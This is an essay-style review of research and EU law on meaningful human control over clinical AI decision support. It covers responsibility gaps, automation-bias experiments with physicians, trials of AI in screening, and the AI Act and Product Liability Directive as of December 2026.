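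The 2020 article's other two authors returned to the subject in *Meaningful human control in shared medical decision making* (Beck, Gerndt and colleagues, 2024). They and their co-authors argue that the law shouldn't hold an individual responsible where this would be normatively inadequate, especially if that person doesn't fully understand how the machine reached its suggestion or how good its training data were. Shared decision-making has to work in a way that makes it acceptable to hold the human in the loop responsible. This is more definite than the 2020 article, which listed an accountable human in the loop as one legal option among several.

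### Patients as co-reasoners

In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* (2024), Salloch and Eriksen object that comanaging data is too narrow a task for patients. Their idea of patients as "fellow workers" draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which reasoning means offering claims that others can question and taking their replies seriously.

The criticism slightly understates the 2020 proposal. Braun and colleagues also wanted patients to comanage the "processes" that use their data, but they never explained what that would involve. Salloch and Eriksen at least describe a way this could improve a decision. A patient doesn't need medical expertise to ask, "Why do you agree with the computer?" A doctor who expects the question has to find a reason of her own, which may protect her against automation bias.

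Their evidence for this is mixed. Research on accountability has found that people think more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know which reasons will be wanted. But Salloch and Eriksen also report that making users of decision support more accountable has done little to reduce automation bias. They hope that a conversation with a patient will put a different, more dynamic kind of pressure on the doctor. It might, but they cite no experiment that tests the idea, and a doctor can satisfy most patients by saying that the computer is very accurate. They recommend that the software display the relevant patient data beside its advice, so that the doctor can check the advice against the data.

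Patients could also improve the systems themselves. In one study of a tool for shared decision-making, a clinician doubted that patients could grasp the concept of uncertainty. Salloch and Eriksen point out that this is a factual claim, which the designers could test by talking to patients.

Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that all this asks too much of people who are ill. They reply that a patient who joins in the reasoning doesn't become liable for the result. That addresses the legal burden but not the effort, and some patients will have little energy for questioning a risk score. Braun and colleagues also admit that they are deliberately vague about how hospitals should put their account into practice, since a screening appointment and a discussion of cancer treatment call for different arrangements.

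### Control in a particular case

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, make a more basic criticism. They say that the 2020 article is too general to show whether clinicians control a system in a particular use, and that the 2023 review doesn't specify the conditions under which control would be secure. Santoni de Sio helped devise the tracking and tracing conditions, and the new paper builds on tracking. Hummel, an author of both the 2020 article and the 2023 review, commented on a draft.

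Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use the case of NarxCare, software used in the United States to estimate a patient's risk of misusing opioids. Doctors and pharmacists see the score in the patient's records. The company has not fully disclosed what goes into the score, but a legal scholar they cite reports that the distance a patient travels to a doctor or pharmacy is one factor. People in rural areas often have to travel far, and people with complex illnesses may see many doctors. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for prescriptions had a cancer diagnosis.

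One woman with endometriosis had a high score, and a hospital discharged her without giving her a chance to explain. It later turned out that her record included medicine for her pet, a mistake she could have corrected if anyone had asked.

Doctors in such cases are formally free to prescribe opioids, but according to the same legal scholar, those who prescribe them to a patient with a high score risk legal liability and the loss of their licence. This is the shift in the burden of proof that Braun and colleagues warned about, and the penalties are much heavier than having to fill in an extra form.

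Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe the harm to patients as epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for wronging people in their capacity as knowers. This injustice can keep a patient's reasons out of the decision. Doctors may treat her as a source of data and ignore what she says. After repeated dismissals, she may lose confidence in her ability to explain her illness, or she may be able to explain it but keep quiet because she expects nobody to listen. In each case the doctor and the software fail to respond to a relevant reason, so the tracking condition fails. Epistemic justice therefore helps to make control possible.

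This account suggests a test, although Pozzi and Santoni de Sio don't set one out. The test is to keep the score fixed and change the patient's reasons. Suppose the woman explains about the pet and the vet confirms it. If the doctor would now prescribe, she and the software together are responding to a relevant reason. If she would still refuse because she fears for her licence, they aren't, even if the hospital's policy leaves her free to decide.

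The test is harder to apply when nobody can confirm the patient's account. Someone who is misusing opioids may also say that the score is wrong, and a doctor who accepted every such claim would not be tracking the relevant reasons either. Epistemic injustice means giving someone less credibility than they deserve, but in a pain clinic, how much a patient deserves is often in dispute. The test also misses the patient who has given up explaining, since she offers no reasons to respond to. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio make a plausible case that risk scores silence patients in this way, but they rely largely on reports that doctors close off conversations after seeing a worrying score, rather than on direct evidence of what patients hold back.

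They also set aside the tracing condition. A doctor might listen carefully to everything the woman says and still not know what went into her score, and would then lack part of the understanding that Santoni de Sio's own earlier account requires.

Their complaint about the 2020 article partly applies to their own paper. They explain better than Braun and colleagues why a doctor may lack control, and they give a case in which she plainly has it. But they leave it to future research to develop concrete proposals and ways of assessing how far patients and clinicians really take part. The authors they criticise already knew about this gap. Hille and colleagues conceded in 2023 that health lacked a robust concept of meaningful human control, and that the texts they reviewed contained little about who should do what or how to put the concept into practice.

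A proposal by van de Sande and colleagues, which Yu summarises, comes closer to a checklist for the individual case. It makes meaningful oversight depend on epistemic capacity, cognitive space, decisional authority and the effectiveness of an intervention. For the woman with endometriosis, a hospital could ask whether the doctor knew what the score measured, had time to question it and could prescribe without risking her own licence. It could also ask whether a pharmacist who saw the same score would have filled the prescription. If the answer to any of these questions was no, the hospital would have found something to fix, but it would still have to decide how much knowledge and time are enough.

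## Who is responsible: theory, experiments and law from 2021 to 2026

When a patient is harmed and the doctor lacked control over the system, someone must still be held responsible. Braun and colleagues had said that AI spreads responsibility over many people, but they had not explained how. Bleher and Braun tried to explain it in 2022, using a "digital tumour board" for breast cancer as an example.

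At an ordinary tumour board meeting, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons agree on a patient's treatment. In the digital version, a neural network compares the patient's data with those of earlier patients, scores each option, such as radiation, drugs or surgery, and lists similar past cases. The network learned from doctors' earlier decisions, so a high score for surgery means that doctors would probably have chosen surgery, not necessarily that surgery is the best option.

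Suppose the software recommends surgery to a woman whose general health makes it dangerous. Her doctor disagrees but gives way because the system has always been right before, and the operation injures her. Bleher and Braun ask about three kinds of responsibility in such a case. *Causal* responsibility concerns what produced the bad recommendation, which could be the training data, the algorithm or the way the doctor used it. *Moral* responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and *legal* responsibility concerns who has to pay. In a German hospital, the head physician is legally responsible for the department, and the management is legally responsible for staff and equipment. The patient may also sue the attending doctor personally.

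If the software worked as designed and the doctors used it correctly, but the historical data contained too few patients like this woman, we can explain the harm by the gap in the data and still not know who is to blame for it.

Bleher and Braun accept that responsibility gaps can occur but deny that AI makes them inevitable. They think gaps arise when diffused responsibility is badly managed. When many people could be responsible, each may leave the matter to the others, like bystanders who all wait for someone else to call an ambulance. A hospital can prevent this by deciding in advance who monitors the software and who handles complaints.

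This is convincing where only a rule is missing. But if nobody could reasonably have known about the flaw in the data, the hospital can't name anyone to blame, even though it can still name someone to pay the woman.

The theory comes with three remedies:

- **Options for control.** Designers should build in ways for people to monitor the software and for patients to manage the use of their data, for example through "dynamic consent", which lets them revise their permissions over time.
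- **Participation.** Patients should help to develop these systems, and hospitals should offer them advice and a way to give feedback, possibly through an app.
- **Fault management.** Hospitals should expect mistakes and have procedures for complaints, compensation and reconciliation. They should also decide how much room doctors have to make mistakes of their own when they decline to use a system.

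Fault management is the most useful of these for an injured patient, because it includes "risk pooling", in which the parties share the cost of harm. A pool could compensate the woman even if nobody found out what went wrong. But Bleher and Braun don't say who would pay into it or how much.

### Is there a gap at all?

The usual argument for a responsibility gap is that nobody is responsible for harm that nobody could sufficiently predict or control. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* sets out this argument step by step. The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to people, they are responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and a machine isn't a fitting target for blame either, then the demand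 to blame someone was mistaken, so there is still no gap. Bleher and Braun borrow another of Tigard's points, that we already hold people responsible for things they don't directly control, such as damage done by their pets.

The second half of the dilemma is unlikely to satisfy the injured woman. She might agree that nobody deserves blame and still want an explanation, an apology and money.

Giubilini (2025), in *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans*, draws on the idea that someone can be answerable for harm without being blameworthy. A lorry driver who hits a child through no fault of his own still owes the family an account of what happened, because he contributed to the harm and had an obligation to guard against it. The same seems true of a doctor who had good reason to trust the tumour board. She can explain why she relied on it, though if the system is opaque she can't explain why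 it recommended surgery.

Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, want to keep all responsibility with humans. They argue that a responsible agent must be able to decide and be aware of its decisions as its own, and that AI systems lack this awareness. Holding people responsible also motivates others to obey the rules and shows that society condemns the act. Punishing software would do neither. The authorities can suspend, reprogram or destroy a dangerous system, but only to prevent further harm. Verdicchio and Perin call for meaningful human control and oppose fully automated systems in medicine.

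Their argument that the software isn't responsible is a good reason to reject the "e-Person", one of the legal options on the 2020 list, but it doesn't follow that the doctor is responsible. That depends largely on whether she could have caught the mistake, which researchers can test.

### Can clinicians catch the software's mistakes?

Braun and colleagues doubted that clinicians could keep second-guessing complex systems, but had no experiment to support this. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The very experienced radiologists got 82.3% of the readings right when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong.

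Showing doctors what the software based its output on may not protect them from its errors. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, report a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations in the form of images gave no significant protection.

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (*Doctors vs. Algorithms*, 2026) asked whether doctors would notice an error if they could see what happened to their patients. They told 105 physicians to imagine treating a rare disease with an unproven drug. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

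The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. But the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50.

The false label helped produce the evidence that seemed to support it. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the other 30, because more of them got the drug. A physician who looked only at recoveries would think the AI had been right. To find the error, she would have to compare recovery rates among the treated patients in each group.

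In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered either way. The physicians still gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, although the correct rating was zero. This time, the two groups recovered equally often, so a difference in recoveries can't explain the result. The physicians also had plenty of evidence that the drug was useless, because each left about 25 patients untreated on average, and about 18 of those would have recovered.

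It would be unfair to call the physicians careless, because they knew nothing about the disease, had no other information about the patients and didn't know whether anyone had validated the AI. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it may have been sensible in that position. That is a good defence of the decisions to treat, but a weaker one of the effectiveness ratings, which the physicians gave after seeing all 60 results.

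### When the team does worse than the software

Dabrock, who co-wrote the 2020 article, later helped to test a real prediction system. Roller, Burchardt and colleagues built the software, which estimates a kidney-transplant patient's risk of severe infection within 90 days, and described it in *When performance is not enough* (2023). Eight physicians at the Charité hospital in Berlin estimated this risk from patients' records, first without the software and then, for different patients, with it.

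The measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who later had an infection got a higher risk estimate than one who didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| | AUC without software | AUC with software |
|---|---|---|
| **All physicians** | 0.630 | 0.622 |
| **Junior physicians** | 0.578 | 0.640 |
| **Senior physicians** | 0.677 | 0.615 |

The software alone scored 0.719, so the physicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates. Instead, the junior doctors improved and the senior doctors got worse. With only four doctors in each group and different patients in the two rounds, this difference could easily be due to chance. But the study shows why a hospital can't predict a team's performance from the software's score. The physicians as a group didn't improve, even though they could see which features had most influenced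 each estimate.

Of the 38 patients who developed infections, the software alone identified eleven whom the unaided doctors missed, while the doctors identified two whom it missed. Roller and colleagues therefore suggest using it as a double check. The doctor would form her own view first, and the software would raise an alarm only if it found a risk she had overlooked. This would keep the software from influencing her first judgement, but she would still have to decide how to respond to an alarm.

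### Trials that found a benefit

AI has helped in some large trials with patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial of mammography screening with almost 106,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which screening may have missed, were no more common with AI. In a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients, software that pointed out suspicious growths raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a possible precursor of cancer, from 40.4% to 54.8%.

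These results are consistent with the experiments with planted errors, because a system that is usually right can help patients overall even if doctors rarely notice when it is wrong. That weakens the case for making doctors approve every output, at least for narrow detection tasks, but a good average result also doesn't prove that humans are in control.

Long use may weaken that control further. After AI became routine at some colonoscopy centres, doctors working without it found adenomas in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The study compared two periods without randomising anyone, so some other change may explain the drop. If the effect is real, doctors gradually lose the skill they need to override the software.

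The evidence on the language models behind chatbots is more mixed. In one randomised trial, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases and physicians without it scored 74%, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Newer models have long since replaced GPT-4, but a better model wouldn't necessarily help doctors who don't know when to take its advice. In another trial reviewed by Sánchez, wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy.

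Researchers studied a language model in use at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya. According to Sebin and Karaman Sebin, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these ended up in the final notes. In 118 other consultations, the reviewers judged that an existing risk had been fully mitigated. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and no serious adverse events that the investigators attributed to the model. Clinicians therefore often let harmful advice through without a measurable rise in treatment failures, though a trial of this kind could miss rare injuries.

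The simulated experiments show that a person's presence alone doesn't make them an effective check, but they can't show how many patients this harms. Researchers plant many errors so that they can measure the response, whereas a doctor in practice may see a serious one only occasionally. She can also examine the patient, ask questions and order another test, but she may be tired and have less time than a volunteer.

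### European law in December 2026

The European Union has adopted versions of two of the legal options that Braun and colleagues listed: an accountable human in the loop and strict liability. Neither applied to medical AI yet at the start of December 2026.

The AI Act requires a human in the loop for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, as Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues explain in *The EU AI Act* (2026). In a survey they cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

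When they wrote in June 2026, these duties were due to start that August. A package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed them. It took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in regulated products. The later date should apply to most AI-DSS, since they usually count as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

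Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendments more cosmetic than real and says that the EU has only gained time. She objects that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems. The experiments suggest a different concern, that it requires something many doctors can't do.

Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, describe a possible failure in which a clinic buys a fast, accurate system, reduces its doctors to checking the output and gives each of them more patients because checking takes less time. The doctors soon accept almost all of the output. When a patient is harmed, the doctor becomes a "liability sponge" who absorbs blame that belongs partly to the manufacturer or to the hospital that designed the workflow. They recommend training and enough time to evaluate the output. Time may matter more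 than training, since trained physicians also followed wrong advice.

Giorgetti and colleagues also read the Act as ruling out fully autonomous decision support. This reading goes further than Article 14, which ties the oversight measures to a system's risks, autonomy and context, and does not require a doctor to approve each output. A hospital could plausibly argue that it meets the oversight requirement if it monitors an autonomous skin-cancer test and can stop it.

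The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, partly determines who pays for an injury, which the AI Act does not. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't negligent. Courts can order it to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. This largely addresses the worry in the 2020 article that opacity would leave injured patients without compensation.

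A patient who blames the doctor or hospital gets less help from EU law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove in such cases, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. National law therefore still governs these claims, and usually requires the patient to show that the doctor's care fell below the accepted standard.

Applying that standard could shift the burden of proof against doctors who disagree with AI. Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to judge a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to side with the patient if AI had flagged the abnormality than if AI had missed it too. This supports the warning in the 2020 article,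 but only for disagreements in which the radiologist misses an abnormality that AI flags. In Europe, judges advised by medical experts usually decide such cases, and they may be better than lay people at accounting for the software's false alarms.

Some patients could still go uncompensated. If a screening test is as accurate as its manufacturer promised, it isn't obviously defective when it misses a case, and a doctor who used it correctly wasn't negligent, so claims against the manufacturer and the doctor would probably both fail. Compulsory insurance, which was also on the 2020 list, wouldn't help if it only covered people who are legally liable. The patient would need a fund that pays even when there was no fault or defect, which is roughly what Bleher and Braun's risk pooling could provide.
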